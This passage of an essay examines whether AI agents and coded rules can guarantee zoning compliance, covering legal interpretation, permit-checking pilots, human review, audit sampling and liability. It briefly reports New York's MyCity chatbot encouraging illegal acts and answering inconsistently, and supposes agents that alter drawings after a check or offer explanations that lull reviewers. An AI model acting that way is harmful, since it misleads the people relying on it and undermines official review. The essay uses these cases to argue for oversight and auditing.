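| Variance | Permission for 3,040 square feet | The board that hears variance applications | A special limit for this lot, with any conditions |
| Existing nonconforming use | A shop that opened before the district became residential | The authority, from evidence about the lot's history | A dated exception, and the events that would end it |
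| Conflict with higher law | A state law that allows a cottage the town forbids | The state law itself if it is clear, otherwise a court | Which rule prevails, and how far |
| Amendment | A cut in the floor area ratio from 0.6 to 0.5 | The council, including any rule for pending applications | Both versions, with their dates |

A nonconforming use is one that was lawful when it began and may continue although newer rules forbid it. To check one, a program needs the history of the site as well as its present state. In the New York Court of Appeals' *Matter of Perlbinder Holdings, LLC v Srinivasan* (2016), an owner had used a 2008 permit to put up a new advertising sign in a district that didn't allow such signs. The sign could have been lawful as a replacement for an older, protected sign, but it didn't qualify, so the permit was invalid. Having spent substantial sums on the sign gave the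 owner no right to keep it up. A checker given only the district's rules and the new sign's dimensions couldn't have determined whether the sign qualified as a replacement.

Conflicts between state and local law can be hard to code. State law normally prevails over a town's ordinance, but it can be difficult to tell whether two rules conflict and how much of the local rule survives. Suppose state law entitles every owner to a 500-square-foot cottage, and a house already uses all 3,000 square feet that the town permits. The cottage might be exempt from the town's limit, or the owner might have to shrink the house to make room for it. A sentence in the state law could settle this, but without one, a court may have to decide.

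These problems are common enough to obstruct research. In *The Impact of Commercial Real Estate Regulations on U.S. Output*, Babalievsky, Herkenhoff and colleagues (2023) wanted to measure how strictly American cities regulate commercial buildings. They report that zoning codes can be ambiguous, face legal challenges and have different meanings in different places, and that the handbooks may be out of date. Some properties also have exemptions, so the limit in the code doesn't apply to them. The economists therefore inferred the strictness of regulation from property tax records, looking for small buildings on very valuable land. That works for a national average, but an agent designing one building needs the actual limit for its site.

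In England, most planning decisions involve this kind of discretion. The law directs the authority to follow the area's development plan unless "material considerations", such as traffic, loss of light or harm to a historic building, indicate otherwise. The authority decides how much weight each consideration deserves, so a proposal that matches the plan has no automatic right to permission. The authority can lawfully refuse a proposal that satisfies every numerical policy in the plan, or approve one that breaches a policy. A guarantee of zero violations would therefore be much less useful for predicting the result in England than for an as-of-right building in New York. Some English rules do suit a checker, because national legislation grants permission in advance for certain small works within set dimensions.

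### Legislation as a program

Researchers have written legislation as code for decades, and their work shows how much a program can do without exercising judgement. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated much of a 1981 law on British citizenship into Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Sadri, then a student, did the translation in two months without expert legal help.

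Under the act's first rule, a person born in the United Kingdom after the act took effect is a citizen if a parent was a citizen or settled in the country at the time of the birth. To find out whether Peter is a citizen, the program starts from the conclusion that he is and works backwards through the conditions. It prompts the user for facts it can't derive, such as Peter's date of birth, and can show which rules led to its answer.

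The program handles many exceptions through negation as failure, treating a statement as false if it can't prove it. A general rule then applies unless the program can show that an exception does. This is convenient, but it assumes that the program has all the relevant information. Sergot and colleagues warn that finding every provision relevant to a legal case is notoriously difficult. The assumption could be dangerous in zoning. If nobody has entered an overlay district with a 25-foot height limit, the program can't prove that the lot is in the overlay and will apply the ordinary 30-foot limit.

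The act also contains vague, undefined phrases, such as "good character". The researchers had the program assume that a vague condition is met and state that condition in its answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. They treated official discretion similarly. One clause lets the Secretary of State, a government minister, replace a 12-month period with six years in special circumstances. The researchers wrote one rule for the standard case and another that applies only if the minister has decided to change the period. A zoning program could use the same method to report that the trimmed house complies if an official finds it compatible in scale. That answer is correct and useful, but the official could still decide either way.

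Even clear provisions took several attempts to translate into code. The first version had a relation "is a parent of". Later sections of the act provided that a man was the father only of his legitimate children, and that his marriage to the mother could make a child legitimate afterwards. Being a parent therefore depended on the date, which meant changing every rule that mentioned parents. Translation also exposed a gap in the act. An abandoned newborn counts as a citizen unless someone shows that its parents didn't qualify. If the parents are later found and didn't qualify, the program has to withdraw its conclusion that the child is a citizen, but the act has no provision for this.

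Newer languages build exceptions into their design. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for statutes in which a general rule comes first and its exceptions follow. Its main example is an American tax rule on selling a home. The rule first exempts the profit from income tax, then caps the exemption at $250,000. Later paragraphs raise the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples and cancel the exemption if the seller used it for a different sale in the past two years.

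Catala is based on prioritised default logic, whose rules have the form

a : b / c,

meaning that if a holds, and b is consistent with the known facts, then c follows. For the invented lot, a could be "the lot is in the residential district", b "no exception applies" and c "the height limit is 30 feet". A second rule would set the limit at 25 feet in the overlay, and a third would give the height allowed by a variance. Priorities determine which rule wins when several apply, so the variance would override the overlay, which would override the general limit. If nobody has ranked two conflicting exceptions, somebody has to go back to the law and decide which one prevails.

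Each piece of Catala code corresponds to a paragraph of the statute, which makes it easier to find the code that an amendment affects. The researchers also proved that the core steps of the program that translates Catala into other languages are correct, and their work on French family benefits uncovered a bug in the official software. But they designed the language for areas such as taxes and pensions, where the law generally doesn't call for human judgement. Even in these areas, the person coding a statute has to make some choices, such as specifying what "two years" means, because Catala measures periods in days.

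Language models can now do some of this translation. In *Code-as-Auditor* (2026), one component turns regulations into code and another checks the result. The code determines separately whether a rule applies, whether the case complies with it and what legal effect follows. This separation would suit zoning well, because a house can break the floor area rule and still be lawful under a variance. A single "pass" or "fail" verdict would not show both facts.

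### A permit that was invalid from the start

The law already determined whether the apartment tower near Park Avenue was allowed, but officials got the answer wrong because they misread the map of a special height district. They had several chances to notice the mistake. According to Bellacosa, the city rejected the first application, from June 1985, because the developer hadn't shown that the building met the district's height limit. It approved a revised version in August, then reviewed the plans again before issuing the permit in November.

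A tool that predicted official decisions would have reported "compliant" that autumn because the buildings department issued the permit, but the permit broke the zoning rules. Bellacosa held that the department had no discretion to issue such a permit. The owner had to remove several storeys from the finished building, according to Law Journal Newsletters (2013).

A better tool would have compared the map with the written boundary and reported that they differed. It could then have applied New York's rule that the written text prevails. Programmers could code that rule because the city had already chosen between the two sources.

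But a correct report of "non-compliant" wouldn't have been final either. The developer had applied for a variance, and the court left that application undecided. If the board had granted it, the extra floors could have become lawful without any change to the building or the district's boundary. A report therefore needs to include the date and any variance it takes into account.

### What counts as a zoning lot

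The dispute over 200 Amsterdam Avenue, also in Manhattan, was about what the zoning text meant. A developer planned a 55-storey apartment building there. New York bases a building's maximum size on its zoning lot, which can combine several parcels, so a larger zoning lot allows a larger building. The developer's zoning lot included parts of four tax lots, which are the parcels on the city's tax map.

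The owner of the invented lot could try something similar by adding a strip of a neighbour's yard, 50 feet long and 10 feet wide. This would raise the lot's area to 5,500 square feet and its floor area limit to 3,300. The original 3,040-square-foot house would then comply without any design changes. A checker that took the lot's area as given would not check whether the strip counts towards it.

Under the city's zoning text, a zoning lot can be "unsubdivided" land or land made up of at least two "lots of record", but the text defines neither term. A 1978 buildings department memo allowed a zoning lot to include "parts of tax lots". The New York Supreme Court (2019), a trial court, quoted the memo in its first ruling on the project. The table shows how the official position changed.

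| Date | Body | Position on the permit |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Department of Buildings | Issues the permit after an audit |
| March 2018 | Department of Buildings | Calls the 1978 reading incorrect, but defends the permit because the developer relied on it |
| July 2018 | Board of Standards and Appeals | Upholds the permit by three votes to one |
| March 2019 | Trial court | Overturns the board's decision and sends the case back |
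| June 2019 | Board of Standards and Appeals | Upholds the permit again |
| February 2020 | Trial court | Orders the city to revoke the permit and have the excess floors removed |
| March 2021 | Appeals court | Reverses the trial court and dismisses the challenge |
| September 2021 | State's highest court | Declines to hear a further appeal |

Justice Perry (2020), the trial judge in *Committee for Environmentally Sound Dev. v Amsterdam Ave. Redevelopment Assoc. LLC*, held that the plain text ruled out parts of tax lots, because allowing them would make the word "unsubdivided" superfluous. The board had made the same kind of argument for the opposite reading, saying that the challengers' interpretation made a reference to lots on a "recorded subdivision plat or deed" redundant. Perry and the board both relied on the principle that every word in a law should have some effect, but they reached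 opposite results. Hart had noted that principles of interpretation can't remove uncertainty, because they are general rules that need interpretation themselves.

Justice Singh (2021), in *Committee for Environmentally Sound Development v Amsterdam Avenue Redevelopment Associates LLC*, wrote for the appeals court that the definition was ambiguous. Nothing in it required "entire" lots, and the board had noted that 28 certificates of occupancy on the same block covered land with partial tax lots. Singh concluded that the trial court should have deferred to the board's reading because it was rational, without holding that it was the only possible one. On this view, the board had the authority to choose between possible readings of the text.

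Apart from the definition, the challenge also failed because the developer had spent about $500 million, the building was substantially complete, and the challengers hadn't asked at every stage for an order to stop construction. *Court of Appeals Declines to Hear 200 Amsterdam Avenue Appeal*, by the developer's lawyers at Kramer Levin, describes the end of the case in September 2021.

A tool that reported "compliant" in September 2017 would have matched the final outcome, but it couldn't have derived that outcome from the zoning text alone. In February 2020, the same report would have contradicted a court order. The tool would have been more accurate if it had reported that the building complied if a zoning lot could include parts of tax lots, that the department had accepted that interpretation since 1978, and that opponents were challenging it.

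The department later adopted the narrower reading for future projects only. An identical zoning lot could now fail to meet the definition even though its wording has not changed. A coded rule therefore needs to include the date of the official reading as well as the date of the text.

### Legal reasoning and legal authority

Yang and colleagues claim that reasoning agents can resolve such disputes as well as detect them. In a table, they rate resolving contradictory rules "using legal reasoning" as well supported by agents and not supported by statistical learning. As with "zero violations", they have no experiment to support this rating. They also list handling ambiguous or conflicting regulations as an open problem.

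The claim is reasonable when the law has already ranked the rules. In New York, the written boundary prevails over the map. An agent could have found that rule and given the developer near Park Avenue the right answer without anyone having to make a new decision. This might have saved the developer millions of dollars.

For 200 Amsterdam Avenue, an agent could have found the 1978 memo, collected the earlier approvals and drafted a persuasive argument for either side. It might even have predicted the outcome of the appeal, but that prediction would have been a statistical judgement, and a persuasive argument doesn't bind anyone. Perry found the buildings department's analysis of the text "cogent" and ruled accordingly, but the appeals court reversed him. An agent's argument has no more legal force than the department's, and probably less.

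*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports early promise from two methods for making models interpret rules more consistently. One gives the model instructions based on legal principles of interpretation, and the other rewrites the rules to make them less ambiguous. Consistency would help a planning department treat applicants alike. But even if every agent excluded the stairwell from floor area, the town's planning department could still decide to count it, and it would be up to the council to settle the question by rewriting the ordinance.

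A legislature could give a program's output legal force. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses pairing legal provisions with code, and notes that the code would have only the authority the legislation gave it. If a state made an agent's interpretation binding, the law would require owners to follow it even where the agent's reasoning was poor. Owners would presumably want a right to appeal to a person.

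### How much of a zoning code is settled

Defenders of planning agents can fairly reply that few houses raise questions like these. Hart agreed that rules have plain cases, and wrote that every legal system needs rules that people can safely apply to themselves without asking an official. A 28-foot house under a 30-foot limit is a plain case, and so are most setbacks. A guarantee that covers only the numerical rules, using the planning department's published definitions, could still save an owner from an expensive redesign, and would leave the official more time for the rule about scale.

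There is little evidence on what share of zoning rules programmers can code. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites Australian commentators who observe that only prescriptive rules are easy to code, and that provisions requiring judgement need a human decision-maker. This doesn't show how many rules are of each kind. The nearest figure comes from Sergot and colleagues, who coded about 50 of the British Nationality Act's 73 pages, or about 68%.

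That figure is a poor guide to zoning. The 50 pages include conditions such as "good character", which the program can represent but can't assess. Much of what the researchers left out was repeals, offences and amendments to other acts, which don't determine who is a citizen. They chose the act partly because it was fairly self-contained and, when they coded it, free of court decisions. New York's zoning text has decades of memos and lawsuits behind it, so it would be much harder to code.

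The share of rules that programmers can code can also be misleading. A more useful figure is the share of proposals for which every applicable rule has a settled meaning. Programmers can code five of the six rules in the invented ordinance, or 83%, but the sixth, about scale, applies to every house, so no house can have a complete guarantee. If the town applied that rule only to houses above 2,500 square feet, programmers could still code only 83% of the rules, but every smaller house could have a complete guarantee on these rules.

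Most developments in New York are as-of-right, but the rules that apply to them can still contain unsettled terms. Both Manhattan towers received building permits from a department with no discretion to waive the zoning rules, yet their owners spent years in disputes over what those rules required. A city could roughly estimate how often its rules need interpretation or discretion by counting past applications that needed a variance, a special permit or a formal ruling on what a term means. The count would miss questions that nobody raised, such as whether the stairwell in an approved house should have counted as floor area.

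## Human review and audit

Even a flawless rule engine needs people to approve its rules and decide the cases it can't. "Human review" can refer to four tasks, each of which supports different premises of the conditional guarantee.

| Task | When people do it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the coded rules | Before anyone relies on the software, and after every amendment | The premises that the check includes every applicable rule and that the code has the right meaning |
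| Deciding cases the software can't | Whenever the software holds a proposal | The premise that the facts are true, when the problem is a missing fact. Judgements about scale lie outside the five premises |
| Reviewing each recommendation | Before approval | For one proposal, the premises about rules and facts, and the premise that the version issued is the version checked |
| Auditing a sample | After approval | No premise in advance, but it can reveal a failure of any of the five, including an unsound checker |

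Suppose nobody has entered the 25-foot overlay limit that applies to the invented lot. A planner who compares the coded rules with the ordinance can fix the gap once for every later proposal. Otherwise, a reviewer has to notice the missing limit for each house in the overlay. Approving the rules is therefore probably the best use of an expert's time. In the test on the airline's refund policy, a few hours of this work removed both wrong approvals. Approving the rules doesn't catch a wrong measurement on a particular drawing, which only a review of that drawing or an audit would find.

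### Automated checks in permit offices

Seattle tested an AI tool called CivCheck from March to October 2025. In July 2026, the city's Daily Journal of Commerce reported that the tool had shown 87% accuracy in finding completeness issues and 92% in assessing design compliance (*Can AI be used to speed the permitting process?*). According to the City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*, AI reads the application documents and turns them into structured data, which ordinary deterministic code then checks.

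Seattle wants applicants to use the tool before they submit. Staff would still review the plans in full and decide whether to approve them. The test covered small residential buildings and used 34 checks for completeness, such as whether the drawings include a scale, and 67 for compliance. Twenty of the compliance checks concern zoning, including height, yards, lot coverage and floor area ratio.

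In its public summary, *Can AI speed construction permitting in Seattle?* (2026), the city recommends a live pilot only for checking whether applications are complete. Each review cycle adds a month or more, and an applicant skips a cycle only if the tool finds every correction that staff would have requested. Finding every correction is much harder when checking compliance, because the city's codes contain thousands of requirements.

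Toronto began a one-year pilot of CivCheck in August 2026. The tool labels each item "likely compliant", "needs attention" or "not compliant", and applicants can explain why a requirement doesn't apply to them. The City of Toronto's *Building Permit Application Pre-Check* describes the results as advisory. Using the tool is voluntary, and staff review every application and make all final decisions.

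Since 1 September 2026, Honolulu's permit office has rejected applications for most small residential projects unless the applicant has first used the same software, CivCheck, according to the Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept. 1*. Completing the CivCheck process doesn't guarantee a permit, and the official review still follows. But a false alarm matters more in Honolulu than in Toronto, because applicants can't ignore the tool.

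Plans that complete the process get a watermark and an identification number that help staff confirm which drawings the software examined. But applicants need CivCheck only for their first submission, according to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions* page. If an owner widens a house while making corrections, the software doesn't check the new width, so only the official review can ensure that the version issued has been checked.

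The department reports that CivCheck saved applicants an average of 40.5 days. Route Fifty's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (2026) gives the times as 73 days before CivCheck and 32.5 after. These figures come from when the tool was optional, so some of the saving may reflect better-prepared applicants choosing to use it. The department's director, Dawn Takeuchi Apuna, says in the article that AI "doesn't necessarily catch or know how to make the decision on" a project's greyer areas.

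The city and county of Los Angeles adopted a different product, eCheck, made by the Australian company Archistar, to help people rebuild after the fires of January 2025. LA County (2025) invited owners of burned single-family homes to upload their drawings and attach the resulting report to their permit application. Many of these owners want a "like-for-like" rebuild, which can't exceed the old house's height, floor area or footprint by more than 10%. The software can compare the two houses' measurements exactly, but no one can measure the old house anymore. Gordon (2025), writing for Archistar, explains that when the company's staff can't find a permit history for the lot, they take the old height from map data. If that height is too high, the height limit for the new house will be too high as well.

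Archistar's staff also reviewed each plan three times before a government planner saw it, according to Gordon. By September 2025, they had processed nearly 200 submissions. An error rate for the finished reports would therefore reflect both the software and the staff reviews, and might not hold if the company removed those reviewers.

*Rebuilding Together* (2026), the county's slides for a January 2026 workshop, lists "Need for human review" as a topic. The slides also include the question of how the county checks the program's accuracy, but give no error rate. In March the tool was still a pilot for fire rebuilds and didn't cover structural calculations, energy documents or plumbing and electrical plans, according to *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026). In both sets of slides, Archistar advertises that some cities allow "full automated approval by eCheck", but it doesn't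 name the cities.

| Place | What the software decides | Who gives final approval | Error figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle (CivCheck, test in 2025) | Nothing binding; it was a trial | City staff | Found 87% of the intake errors it was set up to find; agreed with reviewers on 92% of design checks |
| Toronto (CivCheck, pilot) | Nothing binding; it labels possible problems | City staff | None given |
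| Honolulu (CivCheck, compulsory) | Whether eligible plans have completed the step required before submission | Permit office staff | None given, only time saved |
| Los Angeles city and county (eCheck, pilot) | Nothing binding; it reports passes and failures for each rule | City or county staff | None given |

The emphasis on speed extends beyond North America. Larter and Thacker (2026), in *Speeding up planning decisions with AI*, report that PlanAssist, a tool from Google DeepMind and the UK government, cuts assessment times for householder applications by up to 58%. A city needs to know this before buying the software, but faster assessment can also speed up the approval of unlawful buildings.

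### What Seattle's figures measure

The 87% is CivCheck's recall for the intake errors it was set up to find. Staff had recorded 90 reasons for rejection on 29 past applications. CivCheck had no check for 35 of them, and it found 48 of the other 55. Applicants who fixed everything it found would have resolved 53% of the 90 problems.

CivCheck's results matched city reviewers' decisions in 92% of 1,262 zoning and building-code checks on 57 applications. In 6.4% of the checks, the tool passed something a reviewer said needed correction. In the other 1.9%, it flagged something the reviewer approved.

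The 6.4% matters most for compliance. It amounts to about 81 missed corrections, an average of 1.4 per application. Some applications may have had several and others none, but the figure is far too high for anyone to issue permits based on the tool alone, which the city isn't proposing to do.

The 6.4% is a share of all checks, so it also doesn't show what share of violations the tool missed. If 250 of the 1,262 checks really needed a correction, missing 81 would mean the tool caught 68% of them, a measure called recall. A program that passed everything would then have agreed with the reviewers 80% of the time. If 500 checks needed a correction, the tool's recall would be 84%. Seattle should publish the recall before anyone relies on the compliance checks.

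CivCheck's developers also adjusted the checks during the trial to match the reviewers' interpretations, and the results improved. The 92% is therefore an average over several versions of the tool. The final version may well be better, but the city would have to test it on new applications to find out by how much.

### How reliable reviewers are

Seattle treated its reviewers' decisions as the right answers in its test, as most tests of this kind do, but reviewers make mistakes. New York's buildings department examined the plans for the tower near Park Avenue more than once and still misread the boundary. In the Hong Kong test on fire safety, the researchers dropped some questions because professionals disagreed so strongly about them.

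When the software disagrees with a reviewer, the software isn't always wrong. CivCheck flagged four Seattle applications for lacking a survey of the ground, although staff had accepted them. In one, the site had steep slopes, which normally require a survey, but all the work was inside an existing basement. Staff consulted the geotechnical team and waived the requirement, a sensible exception to the general rule the software had applied. If another reviewer would have insisted on the survey, no tool could agree with both reviewers.

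A reviewer is most useful for catching errors that the software misses. Suppose the software misses 5% of violations and a reviewer working alone misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 0.5% of violations. If the reviewer accepts whatever the software passes, the full 5% still get through, and the city is paying for a review that catches no additional violations. Three reviewers who all start from the same software report could also miss the violations it left out.

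Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough scrutiny. Seattle's staff raised a similar concern in a focus group, warning that applicants might assume a checklist replaces the code and that reviewers might look only at the items on the list.

Seattle's trial sensibly had reviewers do their normal review before they saw CivCheck's verdicts. But it also shows why a city shouldn't treat silence as agreement. Reviewers commented on 86 of the 1,262 checks, and the report treated the rest as implied agreement. Yet the reviewers' final decisions differed from CivCheck's in 8.3% of checks, or about 105. If both figures cover the same checks, reviewers disagreed with CivCheck at least 19 times without commenting.

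A city can measure how much its reviewers over-trust the agent by planting errors in plans. It could alter 100 lawful plans so that each breaks one rule, then mix them into the reviewers' ordinary work, with software blocking permits for them. Half the plans would include an explanation from the agent of why the design complies, and half would not. If reviewers caught the errors in 45 of the 50 plans without an explanation but only 30 of the 50 with one, the explanations would be making the review worse.

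### Reviewing the drawing and reviewing the explanation

An agent might give this explanation for the invented house: "The house is 37.5 feet wide and 40 feet deep, with two storeys. Its floor area is 3,000 square feet, which equals the limit. It is 28 feet high, and the limit is 30." A reviewer who sees only these sentences can check the arithmetic, but a computer has probably done that correctly.

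The agent's explanation repeats its own version of the facts and the rules, so it does not reveal where that version is wrong. The drawing may show a width of 38 feet when the agent used a different figure. The lot may be in the overlay with the 25-foot limit when the agent did not apply that limit. A room that the agent left out of the floor area as storage may have a bed and a large window. A reviewer with the drawing, the zoning map and the ordinance can find all three errors.

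Explanations are still useful if they direct the reviewer to the evidence. An agent could mark the wall it measured and cite the section it applied, so the reviewer could check both. Archistar's reports include an interactive drawing and results for each clause, which should help. Ideally, the reviewer would identify the district, overlays and main dimensions, record a verdict, and only then open the agent's report. This takes longer, so a busy office might reserve it for designs close to a limit and a random sample of the rest. The reviewer also needs the time and authority to refuse a proposal.

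### Auditing approvals

An audit measures the error rate of the whole process, including the human review. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of a city's approvals are wrong, auditors need to examine about 3,000 randomly chosen approvals and find no errors, according to the 3/n rule.

The city should audit a random sample of everything it approved, including cases where staff overruled the software. Auditors should work from the original drawings, land records and ordinance, without seeing the agent's reasoning or the first reviewer's notes. For a few cases, they should have a surveyor measure the lot, because a wrong lot width in the land records would mislead the software, the reviewer and the auditor.

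If auditors do find errors, the city needs a larger sample to support the same claim:

| Wrong approvals found | Random approvals needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,750 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |

The city has to choose the sample size in advance. If it finds an error and keeps adding cases until the result looks acceptable, the 95% no longer holds.

These numbers hold only if auditors notice every wrong approval in the sample. If they notice only a share s of them, a clean audit of n approvals supports an error rate below about 3/(n × s). With s at 80%, 3,000 clean cases support a rate below 1 in 800. To support 1 in 1,000, the city needs 3,750 clean cases if s is 80% and 6,000 if it is 50%.

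Planted errors can also measure what share of errors the auditors catch. If they find 45 of 50, their detection rate is probably near 90%, but the city can be 95% confident only that it is above about 80%. A cautious city would therefore use 80% and audit 3,750 approvals. Because either of the two estimates could be wrong, confidence in the combined claim is at least 90%, rather than 95%. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones, because auditors who notice a house drawn across a boundary may still miss a stairwell left out of the floor area.

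At two hours each, 3,000 audits would take 6,000 hours, or a year's work for three or four people, which is expensive but feasible. Toronto reviews more than 36,000 building permit applications a year, according to *How Toronto is using Clariti's AI to speed up building permit approvals* (2026), so a city of that size could collect 3,000 approvals quickly once it used such software widely.

A town that approves 300 houses a year would need ten years, and its software and ordinance would both change in that time. It could audit all 300 each year, which would catch that year's mistakes if the auditors were good. But a year with no mistakes would only support the claim that the error rate for future approvals is below about 1%. Several towns that use the same software could pool their results for the parts they share, such as how it reads drawings. Each town would still have to check its own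 coded rules.

Audits are also more useful when they happen early. If auditors find the extra 40 square feet within a week, they can have the owner change the drawing, but if they find it a year later, the owner may have to rebuild a wall. New York and Honolulu both let some architects and engineers certify that their own plans comply, so much of the checking happens after the permit is issued. Honolulu introduced its programme as a temporary way to reduce a backlog, and it inspects the building in person before anyone may occupy it (Insurance Journal, 2025). An inspector can find a violation then, but the owner has already paid for the building.

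### Targeted samples and re-audits

A random sample is a slow way to find mistakes. If a city approves 10,000 designs and 10 of them are wrong, a random sample of 500 will most likely miss all 10. Auditors can find more by choosing cases where errors are likely: designs within 1% of a limit, lots in an overlay, rooms the agent relabelled between drafts, and designs that passed only after many attempts.

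Suppose 500 of the 10,000 designs are close to a limit and 8 of the 10 errors are among them. Auditing all 500 finds those 8 errors, and the planning department can correct them and look for the cause. But the rate of 8 in 500, or 1.6%, is 16 times the citywide rate of 0.1%, so reporting it as the software's error rate would be misleading.

The city can still estimate the overall error rate if it also takes a random sample of the rest. If auditors examine 1,900 of the other 9,500 designs and find one error, each sampled design represents five, so the estimate is 8 + 5 = 13 wrong approvals in 10,000. This is reasonably close to the true number, 10, and the audit has found nine of the 10.

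An audit's results apply only to the version of the system that made the audited approvals. If the vendor replaces the language model but leaves the gate and the coded rules alone, the guarantee about the coded rules still holds. But the error rate may change, because a more capable model may produce plans that come closer to every limit and more often pass because of gaps in the code. The new model may also read drawings differently. The city should run the new version on a library of past cases with known answers, have people examine every verdict that changed, and then start auditing a new random sample of approvals. Small adjustments require the same checks. Seattle expects CivCheck to need continuous tuning, so the city's contract should require the vendor to report each change.

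After an amendment, an expert has to approve the new code before the software uses it. If the council cuts the maximum floor area ratio from 0.6 to 0.5, the test cases for the invented lot should include houses just below and just above the new limit of 2,500 square feet. They should also include an application filed before the change, since the old limit may still apply to it. For the first few weeks, staff could fully review every approval that depends on the new rule. Auditors of older approvals need the ordinance that was in force on the date of each permit.

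### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City released its MyCity chatbot in the autumn of 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. When journalists from The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024, the chatbot suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, though the law forbids this. It also told users that businesses could refuse cash and take a cut of their employees' tips, as The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts. A city lawyer could have found these errors before the release by testing the chatbot with a short list of common questions.

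THE CITY (2024) reported that, a week after the first story, the city's chatbot was still running and still encouraging illegal behaviour, under a more prominent notice that told people to check its answers and not to use them as legal advice. This left review to users, who were poorly placed to do it because they were asking about laws they didn't know.

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that problems remained two years after the chatbot's launch. When auditors asked about business trash disposal, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question. The technology office said that more than 95% of responses were accurate. Auditors recalculated the rate using the number of questions people had asked, and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The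 office had also left out answers it classed as having "room for improvement".

Of 70 users who rated the answers in July and August 2025, 50 were dissatisfied. Unhappy users may be more likely to respond, so this 71% is not a reliable estimate of how many answers were wrong. A random sample of answers, checked by people who know the law, would have been much better evidence than either the ratings or the office's figure. The office said it already tested the chatbot for weaknesses, but the only record of the 2023 test it gave the auditors was a one-page summary without enough detail for them to judge the test.

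In January 2026, New York's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the MyCity chatbot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible budget cut. The city had taken it down by 4 February. The chatbot only answered questions and did not approve anything, so its errors could harm only people who acted on them. An agent that issued permits with the same error rate would do more damage, because builders would treat its answers as official.

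### Who is liable for an unlawful approval

*When AI goes rogue*, a column for planners in Planetizen, says that an organisation is accountable when its public-facing AI gets something wrong. That is a good principle for a planning department, but it doesn't settle who pays for the mistake.

In New York, the owner usually bears the loss first, as the owners of the Park Avenue tower and the advertising sign did. The courts' reasoning in those cases does not depend on whether a person or a program made the mistake. A "likely compliant" label from Toronto's tool would be an even weaker defence than a permit, because applicants must accept a disclaimer before using the tool.

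The owner may then try to recover the money from someone else. An AI agent can't pay damages, because it isn't a legal person. The architect or engineer who signed the drawings is the most obvious target, since professionals generally can't avoid responsibility for their work by blaming their software. The software company may be liable under its contract, though such contracts often cap damages. Suing the city may be difficult, because many places protect public authorities from claims over permit decisions. The result depends on local law and what each party promised.

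Responsibility also depends on which premise failed. If the lot was six inches narrower than the survey showed, the surveyor may be responsible. If the code misstated the ordinance, responsibility may fall on whoever wrote or approved the code. If the agent widened the kitchen after the check, it may fall on whoever released the new drawing. A planning department should therefore keep the drawing, the facts, the versions of the rules and the software, and the name of each person who approved something. Without those records, the parties could spend years arguing about who made the mistake.

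A company that advertises "zero violations" could resolve much of this by promising to pay for the correction if a design it passed turns out to be unlawful. That might mean paying to move a wall six inches in the invented house, but it would have meant paying to remove 12 storeys from the Park Avenue tower.
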